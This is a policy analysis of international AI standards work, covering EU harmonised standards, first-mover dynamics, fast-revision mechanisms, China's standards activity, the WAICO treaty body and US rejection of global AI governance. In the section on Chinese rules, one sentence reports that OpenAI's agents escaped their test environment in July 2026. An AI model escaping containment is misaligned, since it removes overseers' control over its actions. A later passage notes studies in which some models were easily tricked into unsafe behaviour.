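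CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It covers the quality-management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when its citation in the Official Journal took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the Commission's request, and the other standards were still in development.

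The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI inside regulated products follow in August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the change, cites the delayed standards as one reason companies faced a heavier burden than expected. When the Commission proposed the delay, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said the EU was not backing down from its rules, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

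An international body would deal mostly with general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested standards for these by October 2026. It instead refers companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

### How long a new body takes

An entirely new organisation has to exist before it can start drafting.

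| Body | Proposal | Body founded | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953, Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations | July 1957 | 3.6 |
| ICAO | September 1944, the American invitation to the Chicago conference | April 1947 | 2.6 |
| WAICO | July 2025, China's proposal in Shanghai | By December 2026 | Under 1.4 |

These figures make the older bodies look faster than they were. Counting from the Baruch Plan of 1946, the IAEA took 11 years to found. The figures also leave out the time between founding and the first standards or inspections. ICAO adopted its first standards in April 1948, and the IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962. If governments proposed an AI body in December 2026 and matched ICAO's pace, they would have its first standards in the middle of 2030. This delay is a good reason to build on the existing network of safety institutes, as OpenAI suggested in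 September 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. An ISO standard proposed on launch day would not yet have completed its 38 weeks of votes.

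If that proposal had required an outside review of any model that scored above 25%, the rule would have seemed in March to be meant for the distant future, but by publication it would have covered every leading model. Rules that name a test, a score or an amount of compute go out of date fastest. Other kinds of rule are less affected. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours does not depend on test scores, and ISO/IEC 42001 asks a company to assign responsibilities and keep records, which made sense before ChatGPT and still does.

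### Does the first standard win?

In 2003 the political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe published the best-known account of who wins in international standardisation. Countries and companies usually want a common standard, but each wants one that matches what it already does. Those that don't get their way have to pay to redesign products, retrain staff and rewrite contracts. Mattli and Büthe argued that the advantage goes to those who hear of a proposal early and come to the talks with an agreed position, and that neither the best technology nor the most powerful country reliably wins.

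Whether a country can do this depends on its institutions. In ISO and IEC each country has one vote. German companies work through a single national organisation, DIN, which passes on news from ISO and settles a common position. American companies work through hundreds of competing bodies, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates only loosely. Mattli and Büthe surveyed American and European companies and found that the European ones generally had more influence.

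The theory fits AI imperfectly. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the Vladivostok meeting that set up SC 42 also appointed an American chair, so the United States was well placed from the beginning. Companies can also get around the national system. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several countries' committees at once. One said that these companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. The early movers in AI may therefore be companies more than countries.

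The legal scholar Anu Bradford described another way to move first, the "Brussels effect". The EU sets a strict rule, and companies that want to sell to its large market apply the rule everywhere because running two versions costs more. Many companies did this with the EU's data-protection law. Other governments may then copy the law, partly because their own exporters already follow it. The argument for AI is that a developer trains a model once and sells it worldwide, so it would not train a separate one for Europe.

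The best evidence that early AI rules stick is the threshold President Biden set in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure that September to define a frontier model in its safety law. Legislators who need a threshold and have no better way to choose one will tend to take the figure that lawyers and companies already know. An older example is the Basel Committee's 8% capital requirement for banks, which has survived every revision of its rules since 1988.

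There is also good evidence against the idea that moving first decides standards. Roberts and Ziosi recall that ISO tried to write the standards for the internet and lost to a newer organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The US government told its agencies to buy equipment that followed the ISO design, but this official approval did not help ISO much because universities and companies were already running networks on the rival protocols, which worked. Early use by many people decided the outcome, and a committee cannot create that by publishing first.

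Publishing first has only partly worked for ISO/IEC 42001. It came out more than two years before EN 18286, and CEN and CENELEC have since adopted it as a European standard, as the Slovenian edition in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) shows. But they wrote EN 18286 for the AI Act, and only that standard gives a company the legal presumption of conformity.

The advantage of moving first is weaker still in AI because systems from different companies rarely need to work together. A developer can change safety tests from one year to the next, whereas a railway that chose a losing gauge has to rebuild its track. Switching becomes harder as auditors, contracts and laws build up around a standard, but in AI most of these are still new. Companies can also treat Europe separately, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU. The EU has postponed its own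 rules, which gives others less to copy.

Moving first therefore seems to matter most for definitions and thresholds, which other lawmakers can easily copy, and much less for test methods. A first-mover argument alone is not enough to support the claim that any Western delay lets China set the rules.

### The case for waiting

If early standards stick, a bad one does lasting damage. An example from Roberts and Ziosi's study of fairness rules shows how a sensible measure can fail when the technology changes. American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule" for hiring. If an employer's software shortlists 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the women's rate is 76% of the men's, which is below 80% and may indicate discrimination. With 42 women, the figure would be 84% and the software would pass.

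A chatbot that helps managers write references does not select candidates, so there are no selection rates to compare. It could still describe women less favourably in thousands of letters. Many bias standards are based on older systems that sort people or things into groups, and a 2024 ISO/IEC specification on treating bias does not specifically cover language models. National laws also differ, and one interviewee said that companies could not lawfully deploy a system in Britain if it followed a standard built on the four-fifths rule.

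Fairness is hard to standardize because people disagree about values as well as methods. Governments would probably agree more easily that a model should not help anyone make a nerve agent. But the science of testing for this is also immature, and a weak test may miss abilities that a more skilled tester would find. A dangerous model could then pass an official test, and regulators and insurers would take the certificate as evidence of safety.

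Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should avoid the "leading edge" and write higher-level standards for well-understood problems, such as how a company manages risk. Faster organisations, including industry groups and the AI safety institutes, would write the detailed test specifications. This division of labour would need closer contact between the standards bodies and the institutes, whose links appeared weak in 2025. It would also leave the most important questions to organisations with less representative membership.

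Committees can avoid part of the problem by standardising how a tester reports a test before they standardise the test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what it thinks an outside evaluation of a frontier model should disclose:

- which system the testers examined, and which tools it could use
- how they tried to bring out its abilities, and with what resources
- how they checked that the results were valid

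Two laboratories could follow this with completely different tests, and a reader could see why their results differed. ISO's own procedure allows something similar. A committee can publish a Technical Specification on a subject that is still developing, and rival specifications may coexist as long as they do not contradict an international standard.

### Tacit acceptance

Treaties can also be slow to change, and the best-known solution comes from shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that writes safety rules for ships. Under its 1960 safety convention, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member countries had formally accepted it, and none of the amendments from the following years reached that threshold.

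The 1974 convention, known as SOLAS, reversed this. Once two-thirds of the governments voting in an IMO committee adopt a change to the technical rules, members accept it by default unless enough of them object. Blocking it takes objections from more than a third of the members, or from members with at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. The period for objections is normally two years and never less than one, and the change takes effect six months after it ends. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this method to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

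The drawback is that silence counts as consent, as it does with ICAO's standards, so a small country with no specialists may have to apply a rule that none of its officials has studied. A government that objects can stay outside the rule. The shipping clause would also be awkward to copy. If AI rules gave a veto to countries that held half of the world's advanced chips, the United States could probably block any change alone. Tacit acceptance also speeds up only amendments, and SOLAS itself took more than five years to enter into force.

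### Thresholds that a committee can change

Lawmakers can write a duty into law and let a smaller group update the numbers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The Commission can change that figure without a new law. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three.

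The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further. If its members fail to reach consensus, they can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which also binds the countries that voted against it. Governments accepted this because they had already agreed on the list and the goal.

With AI, a seemingly technical vote on a compute threshold could be worth billions to a developer. Quick updates also help only if compute is still the right measure, and a committee with the power to revise the 10^25 threshold might keep adjusting it long after it should have chosen another measure.

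### Starting from company practice

A standards committee works faster when it starts with a finished text. Under ISO and IEC rules, a committee can adopt an outside organisation's document as a Publicly Available Specification when there is an urgent market need. The chair can start the eight-week ballot, which requires a simple majority rather than the two-thirds needed for a full standard. Roberts and Ziosi found that such routes were still slow by AI standards and that lighter scrutiny made it easier for companies to write rules that suited themselves.

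Several groups are preparing such texts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, runs a "zero drafts" project, in which a wide range of people help write an early draft before it goes to a standards body. An ANSI-accredited committee began work in June 2026 on a framework for managing frontier risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

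The Appia Foundation is the largest industry effort of this kind. The Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts it, announced it on 17 June 2026 with 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens (Linux Foundation, 2026). Appia will write open specifications that translate general standards such as ISO/IEC's into criteria that an assessor can check. The specifications will have two layers, one for requirements and one for how to assess them.

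Companies will be able to reuse evidence. For example, if OpenAI has already shown that a model meets the relevant criteria, a firm that builds a hospital tool on it passes that evidence on and has only its own software assessed. This would save a great deal of repeated work, but an error in OpenAI's evidence would affect every customer, much as the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX affected other regulators.

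Appia could also reduce a gap that Roberts and Ziosi reported in 2025, when interviewees said that OpenAI and some other frontier developers were largely absent from formal standards work. OpenAI now says it also takes part in SC 42. The drawback is that companies choose the starting point. Appia's initial members are all businesses, with no government, civil-society group or Chinese company among them, and latecomers to a committee find it easier to amend a draft than to replace it.

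Critics have made similar complaints about Europe's official process. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent. According to the European Ombudsman's announcement of the request, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the complainant had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts on their AI committee.

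### Revision on a schedule

Rule-makers can also publish an imperfect rule and set a date for reviewing it. CEN and CENELEC did something similar when they put off the enquiry comments to the next edition. Everyone who complies with the first edition may then have to change their systems twice, and if work on the next edition stalls, the objections stay unanswered.

The Commission must regularly review the AI Act's list of banned practices, and the list has already grown. After the spread of AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, the amending law of July 2026 banned systems built to make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It also banned systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December, less than two and a half years after the original Act appeared. But reopening a law also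 opens its other provisions to dispute, and the same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

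## What part does China already play in making AI rules?

China takes part in the main organisations that write technical standards for AI, and it has signed three of the four general declarations that governments have issued at AI summits since 2023. In 2026 it led the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 38 countries have signed up to. WAICO has a treaty and a governing council but no power over any AI developer.

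### What it means to lead 78 standards

Chinese officials said in November 2026 that their country had led 78 international AI standards. SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, has published 45 standards, so at least 33 of the 78 would have to come from other committees or organisations, or still be unfinished. Many are probably ITU Recommendations, because Chinese telecoms companies and research institutes are very active in the ITU.

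Chinese officials usually count a standard as "led" by China when Chinese experts proposed it or one of them managed the draft. The person who manages a draft has influence because the first text frames the discussion and other members have to argue for changes. But in ISO and IEC, other countries vote on whether to start the project and whether to approve the result, so leading a standard does not let China dictate its content.

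The count also gives equal weight to standards of very different importance. China led ISO/IEC 5392, which describes the components of a "knowledge engineering" system, software that stores and uses expert knowledge. Engineers may find it useful, but regulators are unlikely to base a law on it. ISO/IEC 42001, which auditors use to certify companies, matters far more but would also count as one standard.

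In the ITU a proposal can pass with less scrutiny. Companies can join directly and submit drafts, and under the usual procedure for technical texts a Recommendation passes if nobody raises a substantial objection during a four-week final call. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, found that Chinese local governments offered up to a million yuan a year (about $150,000) to companies that led international standards. Such payments give companies good reason to propose several narrow standards instead of one broad one.

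Outside studies confirm that China's effort has grown, but they are less clear about how much it has achieved. The same business council found that the number of ISO committee secretariats China held rose by 73% between 2011 and 2020, though from a low base. *The Wall Street Journal* counted 830 Chinese documents on wired communications submitted to the ITU in 2020, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. Yet the ITU never adopted the most ambitious Chinese proposal of those years, Huawei's "New IP" redesign of the internet's basic protocols, which Western governments and internet engineers opposed.

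China has probably had more influence where Western companies paid less attention. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including the surveillance-camera maker Dahua, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy.

Nationality is also a poor guide to whose interests a committee member represents. Wael Diab, the American chair of SC 42, was a senior director at Huawei when he took the post. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018.

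### Rules at home

China's position abroad reflects how it regulates AI at home, where officials vet many services before the public can use them. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, the output of generative AI services offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

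A Chinese technical standard sets out how to test this. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions, draws at least 1,000 at random, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Few democracies would accept the political part of that list, and Beijing would be just as unlikely to let foreigners judge what a Chinese chatbot may say. This helps explain why Chinese diplomats insist on national sovereignty in every text on AI.

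The 2023 measures cover only models that a company has offered to the public in China. If a Chinese model escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the general cybersecurity rules would matter more. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Chinese companies could therefore easily meet an international deadline of 72 hours. Passing the reports on to other countries would be a bigger step for the government.

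The Chinese document closest to Western work on frontier risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published the first version in September 2024. That version paired risks, such as biased data or the misuse of models for cyberattacks, with measures that developers and users could take. Version 2.0, published a year later, gave more prominence to the risk of people losing control of AI and proposed grading risks by a system's purpose, level of intelligence and scale of use.

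Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, so China has revised the framework yearly, faster than ISO could revise a formal standard. The government presents the framework abroad as a contribution to global rules. Foreign officials can compare it line by line with their own guidance, which they cannot easily do with China's rules on political content.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

President Xi Jinping set out China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It called for AI to stay under human control, for risk-based testing and assessment, and for a bigger voice for developing countries. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and barriers that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a criticism of American limits on chip exports. Xi backed discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

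Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, in Britain. Both China and the United States have had mixed records since then.

| Summit | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

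None of these texts is binding. China's decision to sign the Paris statement but not the Seoul ministers' statement fits its stated priorities, since the Paris text put more weight on access and inclusion and the Seoul text dealt more directly with severe risks. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did sign separate voluntary safety commitments for companies in Seoul. On military AI, China endorsed a first declaration in The Hague in 2023 but declined to endorse those that followed in 2024 and 2026.

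China prefers the UN, where every country has a seat and developing countries are the majority. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, four months after it had adopted an American one on safe and trustworthy AI. It adopted both without a vote. China can also be confident that nobody will try to exclude it from the UN, whereas the membership rules of the G7 and the OECD keep it out.

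### How WAICO came about

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Chinese officials called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and the new body a "useful supplement" (Pandaily, *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*). The proposal was still a change from 2023, because WAICO would be a separate treaty organisation outside the UN.

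Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea that November. President Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. But no country had formally announced before the signing ceremony that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

On 16 July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed the agreement in Shanghai, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The headline is generous in calling WAICO the first, because the Global Partnership on AI came earlier, though it was never open to every country.

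Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories, which China calls founding members. No G7 or EU country signed at the ceremony, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, and none is likely to sign soon because of Western distrust of a body led from Beijing.

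The first 37 signatories are 16 countries in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. SESEC also repeats a Chinese estimate that these countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, and about two-fifths of those people live in China.

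The 37 signatories of the WAICO agreement include countries with ties to the West, while several countries that often work with China stayed out. Among the signatories, Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the EU, and Kenya is the only founder of the international network of AI safety institutes to have signed. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, but did not sign. Thailand did not sign either, although its prime minister came to the Shanghai conference.

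### What the founding agreement allows

WAICO's functions are broad and mostly cooperative. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the agreement article by article, lists them from Article 3, which also limits the organisation to civilian AI:

- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it
- helping members build skills and capacity
- aligning and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
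- joint research and support for open-source AI
- promoting global governance that converges with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

Of WAICO's six functions, only the one on standards could make it a rulemaker. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, adopted almost the same phrase in a text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. China therefore seems to be pursuing this aim through several groups at once. But the power to align standards is much weaker than the powers of the nuclear or aviation bodies. None of the six functions involves inspecting a laboratory, auditing a national regulator or licensing a model. If a developer in a member country hid a serious incident, WAICO would have no right to look at the developer's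 logs.

A Council of all the member countries takes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. If only that minimum attends and everybody votes, the numbers are:

| Members | Must attend | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
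| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, one vote for an organisation of three members and 13 for one of 29. Those would be enough only if someone present abstained, since abstentions do not normally count as votes. The concern behind the figures is still fair, because a handful of early members could set the rules of procedure and the budget and choose senior staff before most signatories have ratified.

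These voting rules give China no veto, so 18 other members could in principle outvote it. China's influence is more likely to come from being the host, the proposer and the member with by far the most AI technology to offer. Money may add to that influence, since members will pay annual contributions. The scale for these is based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into classes, including a special one for the poorest. The Council may also take members' level of development into account.

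WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort the organisation's purposes. With the Council's approval, a Chinese technology company could therefore help pay for a training programme that uses its own models. Some Western standards efforts have a similar weakness, because companies pay for most of the experts.

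Any state may apply to join, without political conditions, and the Council approves applications. A member can leave with a year's notice. According to SESEC, the Council can also admit non-member countries and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so a cautious government could follow the work before deciding whether to join.

### Is the agreement in force?

The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, a very low number for an organisation with global aims. The standing committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to the text of its decision. China was the first of the 38 to do so, and a few days later it was still preparing the organisation for full operation, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported.

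Russia followed on about 18 November, when its prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the agreement. Vesti, the state broadcaster's news service, reports that he also used the decree to instruct the foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of ratifications.

Klerk, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. No third ratification had been widely reported by early December, so WAICO may not yet exist in law, although countries have signed the agreement to create it.

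WAICO met in Beijing in November, at what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls its first summit. Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics and said some other members liked the idea. They also condemned the use of AI by the United States and Israel in the war against Iran, even though the agreement confines WAICO to civilian uses. If meetings often include such criticism, governments that want to stay on good terms with Washington will be less comfortable in the organisation.

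### China's invitation to Washington

In a *People's Daily* article shortly before the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen, Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, invited the US to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relies on the *South China Morning Post*, reports his argument that the two leading AI powers can compete and cooperate at the same time. It adds that many see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs without depending on China.

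The United States has not joined, and President Trump's rejection of global AI regulation at the UN in September made it unlikely to. China risked little by inviting it. If Washington refused, China could say that it was the open party. Joining would have given the United States one vote in a council where developing countries have a large majority, and a share in decisions that China had so far shaped almost alone. Both sides knew this, so the invitation is weak evidence of how much China wants American participation, although nothing in the treaty would have stopped the United States from joining.

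### A development club

WAICO's early activities look more like aid than regulation. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, cooperation centres with regional groups, and help for 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua lists these pledges, citing Ukraine's foreign intelligence service. If the training places went only to the other 37 signatories, each would get about 27 a year. That would be useful to a small ministry but would hardly change a country's ability to build AI.

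Veronika Blablová, one of three experts quoted in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak Asia-research institute CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries. She thinks people have been wrong to treat it mainly as a rule-setting body, and that its vagueness resembles that of other recent Chinese initiatives. China's own statements fit this reading. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that WAICO's work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

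Governments' submissions to the UN's July 2026 dialogue showed that the demand is real. A country without data centres or AI researchers gains little from a rule about training runs of 10^26 operations, while a working weather warning can save lives this year. Blablová adds that China also looks like the steadier supplier to some governments because Washington has changed its rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models at short notice.

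### A rival rulemaker

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, is more worried in his comments to CEIAS. He sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which China promotes "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state may control its own part of the digital world without outside objections on human rights. On this view, if WAICO trains officials, convenes ministers and coordinates research for long enough, its members will take Chinese practice for granted and argue for it elsewhere, so WAICO doesn't need to replace any existing body.

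Ukraine's intelligence service also describes access to Chinese AI as a tool for long-term influence that needs no open political pressure. The service has an interest in criticising a body that Russia helped to found, but its account of how this influence works agrees with Caster's.

Suppose Zambia, a founding member, wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions in public clinics. A Chinese open-weight model costs nothing to download, and the ministry's two AI specialists have attended a WAICO course, where they learned to test models with a Chinese question bank. They adapt that bank for their tender, so a rival American supplier has to pass a test designed around Chinese models, even though the Council has not voted on anything. If Zambia later wrote the test into national law, neighbouring countries might copy it, as California copied the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

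Blablová also expects standards to spread this way, more through models and infrastructure than through documents. The two readings therefore overlap, because the aid would spread the rules. The effect need not be harmful. Blablová suggests that WAICO could improve safety if it pushed members to test more rigorously, and cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

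The influence China gains by giving its models away has limits. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told CEIAS that the strategy removes the profits that would pay for the next models. Countries can also use a Chinese model without following Chinese rules, and the Zambian ministry could test its model with questions from a British institute.

A WAICO voting bloc might first appear in the older standards bodies. An ISO draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are negative, so 16 of 60 voting national bodies could block it. WAICO's 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the ITU's 194 member states. But many of them probably have no specialists who follow AI standards, and there is no evidence yet that they vote together. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or its members will simply adopt standards led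 by China.

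## What stands in the way of bringing China into shared AI rules?

The US government refuses to put AI under any international authority, which would block an agreement even if Beijing accepted every Western condition. Other obstacles are specific to China. Western groups on AI choose their members partly by political values, American law limits what Chinese companies may buy or learn, and each side doubts that the other would keep its word. Beijing also does not welcome foreign inspectors, because it guards its sovereignty, and it objects to intergovernmental bodies that seat Taiwan.

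### Washington rejects a global authority

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. At the Security Council the next day, his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported international dialogue but warned against letting it turn into global governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Kratsios wanted each country's own representatives to make its laws instead, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

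The US position has hardly changed in a year. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Kratsios told the Council much the same thing in September 2025. He repeated it during the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Both the United States and China signed the summit's non-binding declaration, so Washington will sign a text alongside China as long as the text gives nobody any authority.

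Trump also argues that caution helps China. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and said that only China was happy about it, according to KJLH's *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*. He thinks more guardrails could make the United States lose its lead (NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*). Amodei also fears a Chinese lead, so he wants to keep the limits on chip sales. The two men disagree mainly about whether any agreement with Beijing is possible.

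The race argument is sound against a pause by one side. If American laboratories are eight months ahead and stop for three months while the Chinese ones carry on, their lead falls to five months. If both stop, the lead stays at eight. The argument therefore supports including China in a pause, provided each side can check that the other has stopped. Its strength also depends on the size of the lead. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", in which case a short pause would do little harm. But WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that by some measures Chinese models are already just as capable, and in that case a pause without China would be riskier than he admits.

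Many proposed rules would not slow anyone down. A company that must report a serious incident within 72 hours loses some of an engineer's time and perhaps some reputation, but not months of research.

Others in Washington distrust the companies more than they fear China. Vice President JD Vance compared their requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspects the companies want to shut out newer rivals, and says a company frightened by its own models can slow down without anybody's permission (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). A single company can do that, but its competitors, at home or in China, would not have to slow down too.

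The administration talks to Beijing anyway. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held a dialogue on AI in the week of Trump's UN speech. The first such dialogue took place under President Biden in May 2024. The two governments also discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents, which was still not working in mid-November. These talks involve no third party with authority over either government, so they do not test the American refusal.

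### Groups built on shared values

Western governments built each of their AI groups on an existing circle of partners that did not include China, without holding a vote on keeping it out.

The founders of the Global Partnership on AI tied it in 2020 to human rights, "shared democratic values" and the OECD's AI principles. The United States at first stayed out, fearing that the partnership would lead to regulation. When it joined, Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democratic principles were needed to counter China's habit of "twisting technology". The G7 leaders used the same language about values when they started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Japan later opened a wider friends' group for countries outside the G7, which China has not joined. The network of AI safety institutes grew out of an agreement that the EU and ten countries,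 all American allies or close partners, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

China had no single safety institute to send at the time. That practical difficulty has eased since February 2025, when several Chinese research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

Governments have applied the values test loosely. Singapore, which the monitoring group Freedom House rates only "partly free", was a founding member of both the partnership and the institutes' network. The monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. China endorsed AI principles at the G20 in 2019 that were taken almost word for word from the OECD's, including a line about respecting democratic values, though it plainly does not govern by that line. Closeness to Washington explains the membership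 lists better than either democracy or support for such principles, since several members would fail a test of democracy and China has already endorsed the principles.

A better reason for keeping some of this work among allies is that testing whether a model can help make a pathogen requires finding the prompts that bring out that ability, and those prompts are themselves dangerous. No government will readily give them to a rival's security services. But this concern applies to only a small part of what a standards body would do. Sharing a scale for grading incidents or a template for test reports would not reveal anything like that.

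Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate standards among themselves and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" separately. OpenAI has also called for an American-led coalition, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, pointed out that the call came while Washington was making tentative approaches to China. A small group can write standards faster, but China would then receive a finished text and have to choose between signing it and promoting its own. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that exclusive cliques lead to fragmented technical standards and systems that cannot work together. China has set up its own organisation in Shanghai, although any state can apply to join it.

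### Chips and Pax Silica

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limit. In January 2025 President Biden extended license requirements worldwide, but Trump's officials never enforced that rule. Chinese companies could therefore rent computing power in places such as Singapore, as HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* explains.

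Trump has since both loosened and tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. About a year ago he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, and his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all were as fast as an H100, they could carry out about 31 training runs of 10^26 operations at once, each lasting 100 days. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the most advanced chips bound for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The department said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits by using data centres in third countries (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

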